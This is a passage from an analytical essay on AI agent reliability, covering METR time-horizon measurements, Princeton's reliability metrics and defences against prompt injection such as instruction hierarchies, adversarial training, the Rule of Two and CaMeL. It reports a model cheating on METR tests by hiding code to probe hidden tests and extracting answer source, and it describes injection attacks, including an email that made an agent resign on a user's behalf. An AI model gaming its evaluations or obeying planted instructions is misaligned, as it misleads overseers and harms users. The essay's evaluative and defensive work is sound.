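Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, objects that 50% is too low a bar. A shop could not use an agent that got half its refunds wrong. METR replies that 50% is the easiest level to estimate and that the 80% trend is similar. But in a January 2026 note on the metric's limits (METR, 2026), one of its main developers agreed that some work requires success rates of 98% or more. The developer estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. Those tasks would also have to be almost free of errors, because if 2% of them were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%. METR is therefore extrapolating when it expects high reliability to follow the same trend.

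Some newer results count only the tasks a model completes on every attempt. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions in a test on real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Without its score on single attempts, the 37.5% it missed at least once could reflect either inconsistency or questions it could never answer. Researchers at Princeton compared reliability and accuracy directly and found that reliability had lagged behind.

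Another objection is that METR has few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, noted that the older suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which leading models were improving in 2025. The newer suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. With so few tasks, a handful can change an estimate considerably. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few of them. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on only five tasks, chosen to assess its effect on AI research.

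METR responds that the trend matters more than any one model's figure. This is reasonable, since task lengths in the suite range from seconds to more than 20 hours, and twofold errors do not hide growth on that scale. The 80% horizon of Mythos Preview is also well below the 16-hour limit, but it comes from the same curve as the 50% horizon, so results on the longest tasks still affect it.

Cheating makes the estimates harder to interpret. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that the model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often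 with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. Counting these runs as successes credits the model with work it did not do, but counting them as failures may underestimate what it could have done without cheating.

METR notes that the wording of prompts can also affect how often a model cheats, so supporters of this view can fairly attribute some of the cheating to the tests. But cheating is still a problem for the view, because a more capable model may also be better at passing a check without doing the work. If the shop judged its refund agent by how many complaints it closed, the agent might learn to close them without refunding anyone.

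In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that progress on benchmarks has not carried over to real work. Earlier, he read OpenAI's data as showing that its agents' 80% horizon on the company's own research tasks stayed near 15 minutes from January to July 2026. In November he wrote that newer data showed some growth between June and October, but far less than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. He attributes the difference to benchmarks that favour clear-cut tasks with automatic scoring, while real work is messier.

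METR's findings support part of this explanation. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and their results fell substantially when METR assessed the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Time horizons for visual computer use, in which an agent works from what is on the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. But METR found similar exponential trends across fields, so a short horizon in one field doesn't mean progress there is slow.

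That reply does not answer Naam's claim about growth. A better reply might be that OpenAI's staff give agents harder work as the agents improve. Measuring tasks by how long they take a person adjusts for length, but two one-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty, so the measured horizon could stay flat while the agents got better. Comparing old and new models on the same real tasks would test this.

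### What the view predicts about tool faults and attacks

If capability brings reliability, newer models should lose less of their performance than older ones when researchers plant the same faults in their tools. They should respond more sensibly to error messages and notice more often when a result contradicts earlier context. After a refund request times out, they should be more likely to look up the payment before trying again.

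Time horizons are weak evidence for these predictions because METR's tests leave out many of the faults that a deployed agent would have to handle. METR adjusts the harness to remove spurious failures and restarts runs when the infrastructure breaks, which is sensible for measuring ability on software tasks.

The view holds for attacks only if their success rates fall from one generation of models to the next, even when attackers revise their attacks for each new model. This doesn't follow from the compounding formula, which treats errors as accidents, whereas an attacker looks for inputs that cause them. Suppose one wording in a million makes the refund agent obey a delivery note. Ordinary customers will almost never write it, so it hardly affects the agent's average success rate, but an attacker who finds it can use it on every order. A model could therefore make half as many ordinary mistakes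 and be just as easy to hijack.

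## The view that reliability must be measured and built separately

A refund agent that fails predictably can be more useful than another with the same success rate, because the shop can tell which requests are likely to fail and pass them to a person.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton University argue that average success rates hide such differences. They conclude that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy (the share of tasks an agent completes) but only small gains in reliability. They infer that developers have to measure reliability separately and work on it directly.

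### Ideas from aviation and nuclear power

The Princeton researchers took their idea of reliability from industries where failures can kill people. Aviation standards require flight-critical software to behave the same way every time, and manufacturers test equipment against heat, vibration and lightning. Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a reactor could fail and estimate how likely each is. Both industries also weigh failures by their consequences. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours but accept more frequent minor failures.

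The researchers drew four dimensions from these practices. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness, in their narrower sense, is whether its success rate holds up under accidental changes, such as a tool fault or a reworded request. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong. Safety is how rarely the agent breaks its operating rules and how little harm results when it does.

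Engineers define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* explains why this definition doesn't yet suit agents. Customers can write anything to a refund agent, the shop's software keeps changing, and it isn't obvious whether a correct refund counts as a failure if the agent skipped the identity check. The researchers therefore call their metrics a working operationalisation, not a new definition. A score of 0.85 doesn't estimate how often an agent will fail in service, as an aircraft maker's figures do for a part.

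### The twelve metrics

Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action in the same proportions |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
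| Consistency | Resources | Whether the runs have similar costs, such as time and money |
| Robustness | Faults | How well success holds up when tools time out or return errors |
| Robustness | Environment | How well it holds up when data formats and parameter names change |
| Robustness | Prompts | How well it holds up when the request is worded differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
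| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | How close stated confidence comes to the actual result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | How mild the violations are in the other tasks |

Outcome consistency starts from $\hat p$, the share of runs of a task that succeed. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is at most 1/4. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives the task's score:

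$$1 - 4\hat p(1-\hat p) = (2\hat p-1)^2$$

The consistency metric is the average of the scores for all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. A task also scores 1 if the agent fails all five times, because the agent's behavior is consistent. A preprint from February 2026 used a faulty formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so its consistency figures are out of date.

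Fault robustness compares the agent's accuracy with planted faults to its normal accuracy:

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\,1\right)$$

An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.90. The metrics for changed environments and reworded prompts work the same way.

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. If a refund agent gets 70 of 100 requests right and reports 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence gives the shop no help in choosing which refunds to check, so it has no discrimination. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score takes both into account. It counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and averages over all tasks:

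$$\text{Brier score} = 1-\text{average of }(\text{confidence}-\text{result})^2$$

The next table shows three ways in which the same agent, right 70% of the time, could report its confidence.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% every time | 0.70 | None | 0.70 |
| 70% every time | 1.00 | None | 0.79 |
| 95% on successes, 30% on failures | 0.88 | Perfect | 0.97 |

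The agent in the last row is less well calibrated than the one above it but much more useful, because the shop could find every mistake by checking only the low-confidence requests.

The safety score follows the usual formula for risk in engineering, probability multiplied by severity:

$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}})$$

Here $1-S_{\text{comp}}$ is the share of tasks with a violation, and $1-S_{\text{harm}}$ is the average severity of the worst violation in each of those tasks (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high).

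The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. The researchers leave safety out because an average could hide rare disasters. But the safety score is also an average, so it can hide them too. An agent that breaks a rule mildly in 10% of tasks gets the same safety score, 0.975, as one that breaks a rule severely in 2.5% of tasks.

### How the researchers tested agents

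The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, a set of general research questions that each have one short correct answer, from which they used the 165 validation questions. The easiest take one or two steps, and the hardest take six or more, with web browsing, code and files. People usually get over 90% right.

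The other benchmark was the airline part of τ-bench. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and uses tools to change bookings or issue refunds. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the rest. They also blocked several ways for agents to access GAIA's answers.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the models' randomness to zero where they could, but results still varied, for instance because of tiny rounding differences in the servers' calculations. They then changed the conditions:

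- GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reworded each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.
- Software changed the format of the tools and their data, so that 14:00 became 2:00 PM, for example.
- Each tool call had a 0.2 probability of triggering a fault.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the records of the runs for broken rules.

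The fault test was milder than its fault probability of 0.2 suggests. In the published procedure, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent therefore sees a fault on only $0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3$, or about 2%, of its calls. Nine out of ten of these faults are timeouts or explicit errors, and no category covers plausible but wrong values. This helps explain why agents coped much better here than in the tests by Tian and colleagues.

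The rewordings were not always equivalent to the originals either. One sample question in the paper asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but a reworded version asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. Other rewordings may have made a question harder by making a detail vaguer. The paper describes no check on their meaning beyond the instructions to GPT-4o, so its measure of prompt robustness partly reflects the quality of the rewordings.

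### What they found

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard, gives the corrected scores. Accuracy averaged over the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Over the two years of releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. The study includes nothing newer than May 2026, so it does not show whether GPT-6 Astra continued this pattern.

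Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 shows how much the results depend on the benchmark.

| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.8% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Safety | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Overall reliability | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The researchers suggest that agents can handle τ-bench more consistently than GAIA because τ-bench has a small, fixed set of tools, while GAIA lets them search the open web in many different ways. The shop's refund agent is closer to τ-bench, and an agent that researches suppliers online is closer to GAIA.

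GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 for outcome consistency on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. A question that an agent answers correctly in only some of five runs loses between 0.64 and 0.96 of a point, so GPT-5.5 must have had mixed results on roughly 42% to 63% of the questions. The most consistent agents scored 0.84, which implies mixed results on about 17% to 25%. For a large share of the questions, a single run therefore doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 can answer reliably.

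In a commercial test described in Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, even the best of 18 models, GPT-5.5, succeeded on all five attempts at only 52% of business tasks. Toloka designed and graded the test itself, and inconsistency may not explain all of the other 48%.

The agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. The researchers see this as a weakness in planning. The gap is partly a result of the metrics, since two runs with the same sequence of actions always have the same mix of actions, but two runs with the same mix can differ in sequence. Order also matters only in some cases. The refund agent can look up the customer's name and her purchase in either order, but it shouldn't email her that the money is on its way before the payment has gone through.

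Costs also varied between runs of the same task. GPT-5.5's resource score on GAIA was 0.61, which means the typical spread was about half the average cost.

#### Faults, formats and wording

Most agents scored close to 1 for handling faults and changed formats. On GAIA, only one of the 15 scored below 0.95 for faults, and none scored below 0.91 for changed formats. Scores for reworded prompts ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA scored 0.77 for reworded prompts, which means rewording the questions cut its accuracy from 68.5% to about 53%. On τ-bench, rewording reduced the accuracy of most of the leading models only slightly.

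The researchers find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but not with different wording. The test conditions may explain some of the contrast, because every reworded run contained a changed request, while in many of the runs that tested for technical failures, the agent would have encountered none. An agent that makes ten tool calls has about a 19% chance of encountering at least one failure.

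#### Confidence

Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, and some of the newest models did worse. The most accurate agent on GAIA, which got 79.2% of questions right, scored only 0.57 for discrimination, while the least accurate, at 12.9%, scored 0.73. The most accurate agent's confidence matched its overall accuracy fairly well but did little to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

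The confidence ratings came from asking the agent afterwards. Other methods, such as training a separate model to predict failures, might work better. The researchers chose self-assessment because they consider it the only practical method for most people who use these models through the companies' standard interfaces.

#### Model size

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a problem. That may be right, but part of the result can be explained more simply from the formula, since a weak model can be consistent by failing every time. If an agent's average accuracy is $a$, its outcome consistency is at least $(2a-1)^2$, provided both figures come from the same runs.

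| Accuracy on GAIA | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Actual outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 12.9% | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 25.7% | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| 62.8% (GPT-5.5) | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| 79.2% | 0.34 | 0.84 |

The weakest agent has the same score as one six times as accurate, but its failures guaranteed more than half of that score. The second row is better evidence for the researchers' explanation, because that agent's score is well above its minimum.

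#### Broken rules

The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and most violations were of low or medium severity. The most common was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a charge or refund, which a shop would most want to avoid. These results depend on GPT-4o's judgement. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends that researchers who use a language model as a judge should report, where possible, how well it agrees with human labels. The Princeton researchers leave human validation of their safety metrics to future work.

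### Would better models make this unnecessary?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that reliability needs its own metrics while models still make mistakes, because two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Those who think reliability comes with capability see separate metrics as a temporary concern, since a model that never made a mistake would also be consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence. The paper answers that this argument holds only in the limit of perfect accuracy. Current models are far from that limit on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

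This reply is right about current models, but the change would be more gradual than it suggests. By the formula above, an agent with 90% accuracy must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.64, and one with 99% accuracy at least 0.96. Consistency therefore becomes less informative well before accuracy reaches 100%. Robustness remains informative, since an agent could get 99% of ordinary requests right and still fail when a tool's format changes.

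The dashboard's figures also support the capability view more than its headline does. Across the 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The Brier score depends on raw capability, although the researchers describe their four dimensions as independent of it. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, as in the first row of the confidence table. Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the difference in reliability between the highest- and lowest-ranked agents. Without it, the correlation between accuracy and the average of the other two dimensions falls to about 0.55.

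It is also hard to judge on this scale whether a gain is small. From the lowest-ranked agent to the highest, the failure rate falls by about 70%, from 83.3% to 25.4%, while the distance from perfect reliability falls by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13. Reliability still improves less than the success rate by this measure, but the gap is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

In *New Paper*, an essay on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slower progress isn't necessarily slow. They write that extending the preprint's trend in a straight line would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years, but they reject that projection because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. Ord's model also treats each extra nine as an equal step, but puts the steps only one to two years apart if current trends continue. The two sides could therefore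 agree on the shape of the curve and still disagree about how quickly reliability will improve.

The evidence for building reliability separately is weaker than the evidence for measuring it separately. Calibration and safety improved while consistency and discrimination hardly did. To the researchers, this suggests that companies trained for calibration and safety, but they can't confirm it because the companies don't publish their training methods. The study compares finished models rather than training the same model with and without a reliability target, which would directly test whether targeted work succeeds where general progress does not.

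### How the scoring affects the conclusions

The overall score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability. Within consistency, outcomes, actions and resources count equally, so reaching the same result each time counts for only a ninth of the total. A shop would probably care more about getting the same result than about whether each refund uses the same amount of computing. The researchers accept that their weights are subjective and advise people to look at the metrics that matter for their own use. They also note that consistency can be undesirable, for example in a brainstorming tool, which should vary its ideas.

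*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, adds the dimensions of recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. Albayaydh and colleagues call the four-part framework one candidate template for evaluating agents before deployment, which seems fair for now.

The robustness ratios can make weak agents look better than they are. Suppose reworded requests cut one agent's accuracy from 80% to 72% and another's from 20% to 19%. The weaker agent scores 0.95 and the stronger one 0.90, although the stronger agent still completes almost four times as many tasks. A weak agent may also solve only the easiest tasks, which are less likely to go wrong when conditions change. On GAIA, an agent with 34.4% accuracy scored 1.00 on all three robustness metrics. Another, with 25.7% accuracy, had a higher overall reliability score than GPT-5.5 (0.82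 against 0.79), though few people would prefer it for research. These scores are useful only alongside accuracy, and the researchers present them that way.

The τ-bench results are also imprecise because they cover only 26 tasks. Each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy, so small differences between models on this benchmark mean little.

The study used one harness for each benchmark, so it can't separate a model's reliability from the harness's. A different harness can change results considerably. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard run by the same group, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on another benchmark, CORE-Bench, when it ran in a harness that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. That result concerns accuracy, but a harness could affect reliability just as much, for example by checking whether a payment went through before retrying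 it or by enforcing the order of the steps. If so, the software around models could provide some of the reliability they lack, which would support the case for building it separately.

The Princeton researchers also deliberately left out adversarial tests, although *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, lists robustness to attacks alongside robustness to faults, environments and prompts. High scores on their metrics are weak evidence of security, because nobody chose the rewordings to make the agent fail. Consistency can even help an attacker. If the refund agent obeys the false £500 approval in a delivery note every time it reads the note, it is perfectly consistent, and the attack will keep working.

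### When nobody reviews the output

How reliable an agent needs to be depends partly on whether a person checks its work before it takes effect. The Princeton researchers call it augmentation when a person checks the work, as when a programmer reviews a coding assistant's suggestions. They call it automation when the agent's output is the final action, as when a refund agent pays customers directly. They suggest that human review is why coding assistants spread widely despite being unreliable.

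A simple calculation shows the difference. If the agent is right with probability $p$ and a reviewer catches a share $c$ of its errors, the share of requests that end in an uncaught error is

$$(1-p)(1-c).$$

Suppose the shop will accept one uncaught error per 1,000 refunds. With a reviewer who catches 95% of errors, the agent can be wrong 2% of the time. Without a reviewer, it can be wrong 0.1% of the time, so it has to make one-twentieth as many errors. This assumes the reviewer stays alert, but people tend to trust automated systems too much, and a reviewer who has approved hundreds of correct refunds may start to approve new ones without looking. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, the agent can be wrong 0.2% of the time.

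Discrimination determines how much a business gains from reviewing only part of an agent's output. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests, gets 100 wrong, and passes the 200 it is least confident about to a person who corrects every mistake in them. With perfect discrimination, those 200 include all 100 errors. If the agent's confidence is no better than guessing, they include only about 20, and the other 80 go uncorrected. The weak discrimination scores on GAIA are therefore a serious practical problem, because partial automation depends on the agent flagging the outputs most likely to be wrong.

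Rabanser and colleagues think agents doing high-stakes work unsupervised need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a separate concern, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. Neither benchmark could confirm that an agent had reached that level. A tester would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, and about 300,000 to show that it fails less than once in 100,000. The five ordinary runs of each τ-bench task total 130, and repeated runs of the same task aren't independent evidence about new ones.

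Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), filed with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recommends that organisations set minimum scores an agent must meet before it leaves a test environment, and that they test it again at regular intervals. The minimum would depend on the job, so an agent that handles payments would need higher consistency and safety scores than an internal research assistant. The filing warns that a company that upgrades to a more accurate model may get a less consistent one.

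The filing also stresses ways to undo an agent's actions, which matter most when no person can stop a mistake beforehand. If the shop held each refund for a day, staff could cancel any wrong ones, but they could not recall an email that sent one customer's address to another.

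## Whether to train models against hostile instructions or limit what agents can do

Suppose the refund agent reads the delivery note that falsely claims staff have approved a £500 refund. The attack fails if the model ignores the note or if the refund tool can't pay more than the £38 the customer spent. Many developers both train models to ignore such notes and limit what the tools can do, but they disagree about which to rely on when a mistake would be expensive.

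### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared a language model to an operating system that runs every command with full privileges, whoever wrote it. Real operating systems rank users and programs, so an ordinary program can't change protected files. The paper proposed training models to rank instructions in a similar way, so that when two conflict, the model follows the one from the more trusted source.

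OpenAI now ranks its own system message first, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's messages and anything a tool returns. In the refund example, the shop is the developer, the customer is the user, and the delivery note arrives in a tool result.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking in terms of acceptable responses. Let $B_0$ be the set of all responses the model could give, and let $C_i$ be the set of responses that satisfy source $i$, counting from the most trusted. Then

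$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if some response is in both sets}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each source of instructions narrows the set of acceptable responses. If following a source would leave no acceptable response, the model ignores that source. The shop's instructions rule out refunds above the price paid. If a note demands a £500 refund for an item that cost less, no response can obey both the shop and the note, so the model should ignore the note.

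The rule is less helpful when the note doesn't contradict any other instruction. Suppose it tells the agent to copy the confirmation email to another address, which the shop hasn't forbidden. One response can satisfy every instruction, so by the formula the model should comply. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) goes further than the formula and says models should ignore malicious instructions in tool results. But this requires the model to judge what is malicious, which is harder than spotting a contradiction.

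### How developers train on attacks

OpenAI describes three ways this training can go wrong. A model may break a rule because the rule was too complicated, not because it ranked the sources wrongly. If another language model grades the answers, it may reward the wrong ones. The model may also learn to refuse anything that looks risky, such as every request that mentions a password.

Guo and colleagues therefore used simple rules that a short program could check, such as answering only in valid JSON (a common data format) or never revealing a PIN. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure.

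A second model, with no safeguards, played the attacker. It wrote a message intended to make the first model break the rule, tried it, and revised it based on the result until it ran out of attempts. The first model then answered the final message several times, and reinforcement learning favoured the answers that kept to the rule. Because the attacker always faced the latest version of the first model, its attacks had to become harder to resist as training went on.

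This training raised the average score of GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, from 84.1% to 94.1% over 16 robustness tests. But people who adapted their attacks to the trained model still made it break the ranking about 12% of the time. The model's maths and science results barely changed, but its win rate in ordinary chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

Other researchers want training to reflect how serious each violation is. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels of trust and treats violations of the highest-ranked instructions as the worst. For the shop, exceeding the refund limit would then be a worse failure than ignoring a customer's request for a short reply.

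OpenAI uses a similar loop for ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacking model that also learns from its own successes and failures. The model tries a planted text on a simulated agent, reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the text before settling on a final version.

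One of its attacks was an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on attacks like this and then searches for more.

### What the companies claim

OpenAI says the Atlas loop found attack strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. The loop's attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which gives it an advantage over outside attackers. In December 2025, OpenAI released a newly trained version of the agent to all Atlas users. The company still writes that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

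Google DeepMind has used the same general method, adversarial training, on Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers this training, its use alongside other defences, and tests of Gemini 2.5 with adaptive attacks, which attackers revise to suit the model or defence they face. Google DeepMind researchers also developed CaMeL, a design that protects the agent without retraining the model.

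In 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for its coding agent Claude Code on three subscription plans, according to Willison in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. Auto mode lets the agent work with fewer requests for approval. The decision signalled Anthropic's confidence and shows how much risk the company will accept, but it does not show how often attacks succeed.

The best argument for training is that nobody can write a rule for everything an agent might do wrong. A cap on refunds would not stop planted text from making the agent tell a customer that a dangerous kettle is safe. Training can help because it affects everything the model writes. It also protects people who connect an agent to their own mix of tools and never set any limits.

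However, training can't guarantee that a model will resist hostile instructions. Developers can't test every possible wording, so a model that resists every attack they found may still follow one they missed.

### Why a low failure rate may not be enough

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", thinks this rules out training as the main defence. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he writes that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". If the standard protection against malicious database commands failed 1% of the time, attackers would quickly break into the sites that used it.

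The argument depends on attackers being able to keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

This is pass@k from the attacker's side, because the attacker needs only one success in k attempts. Real attackers may do better than the table suggests because they can learn from failures and reuse wording that works. But the shop can make repeated attempts harder, for example by blocking an account after its second suspicious note.

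Whether a low success rate matters also depends on what a success is worth. If each attempt costs an attacker £5 in time and postage and a success pays £500, the attack is profitable when more than 1% of attempts succeed. If the tool caps payments at £38, more than 13% have to succeed. Attacking a model that obeys 2% of planted notes would therefore be profitable only without the cap. So OpenAI's aim of raising the cost of attacks is reasonable where losses are small and capped, but less reassuring for an agent with access to customer data, where one success could expose thousands of people.

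### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can follow a planted instruction to collect private data and send it to the attacker. It can send the data by email, or by loading an image from a web address that contains the data.

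According to Willison, companies fixed most of the reported cases quickly, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data could leave. But they can't do this for users who combine tools from different suppliers. One tool may read private files, another may read public web pages, and a third may send messages, with nobody responsible for the combination.

The refund agent has the full trifecta, since it reads addresses and delivery notes and sends email. But the trifecta concerns data theft, and the £500 attack steals money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both. It advises that, until models can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, an agent should have at most two of the three properties below in one session. If it needs all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise it.

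| Property | In the refund agent | A possible restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Reads untrustworthy input | Customer messages and delivery notes | Leave delivery notes out of look-up results |
| Can reach private data or sensitive systems | Order records and the payment service | Open only the orders of the logged-in customer |
| Can change something or communicate externally | Refunds and emails | Pay only the original card, up to the price paid, and email only the address on file |

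Leaving out delivery notes would help, but a customer could put the same instruction in the message itself. The agent also needs order records to do its job, so the last row is the most practical place to restrict it. Meta gives the similar example of an email assistant that may read anything but may write only to trusted recipients unless a person approves the draft.

An agent's permissions can also change partway through a session. For example, it could research suppliers on the open web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal records. The switch has to be one-way, because text from the web is still in the agent's context.

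Meta does not present the rule as complete protection. An agent that follows it can still give false answers or make ordinary mistakes, and a user may approve a harmful action without reading the request. The rule is also hard to apply to some work, such as background processes that run unattended.

### Least privilege and confirmation

Meta describes its Rule of Two as a supplement to least privilege, an older security principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. The Rule of Two limits how many kinds of access an agent has, while least privilege also limits how much of each kind it gets. For example, an agent that can issue refunds may not need to choose the amount or the card. The shop could give it a tool that takes only an order number and looks up the price and card.

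Such a tool also prevents accidents. The agent can't pay £380 instead of £38 if it never supplies an amount. But the tool is less flexible, since it can't refund one item from an order of five unless the shop adds a way to specify the item. The agent could still refund the wrong order, so the tool should check that the order belongs to the customer and hasn't already been refunded.

Confirmation is most useful for irreversible actions. OpenAI designs its agents to ask before some consequential actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. It advises users to check these requests carefully and to give the agent narrow tasks, because a broad prompt like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" makes it easier for planted instructions to influence the agent.

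Even careful reviewers make mistakes when they are tired. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. The shop should therefore ask staff to review as few refunds as possible. If the tool can safely pay ordinary refunds to the original card, staff need to review only the exceptions.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

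Under these limits, the same model still reads hostile text and chooses the next action. Other designs separate the two jobs. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft. The paper recommends several designs that prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks in exchange for more security.

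*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed an early version. A privileged model has tools but never receives untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The quarantined model stores its answer under a label, such as "email summary 1", which the privileged model can use to have the software display the answer without receiving its text.

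This protects the choice of actions but not the data they use. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return their own address instead. The assistant then carries out the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds a check on the data. The privileged model first writes the whole plan as a short program, using only the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. For the kettle, the plan might be:

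```python
order = look_up_order(4417)
if order.days_since_delivery <= 30:
    issue_refund(order=4417, amount=order.price_paid)
    send_email(to=order.email, body="We have refunded your order.")
```

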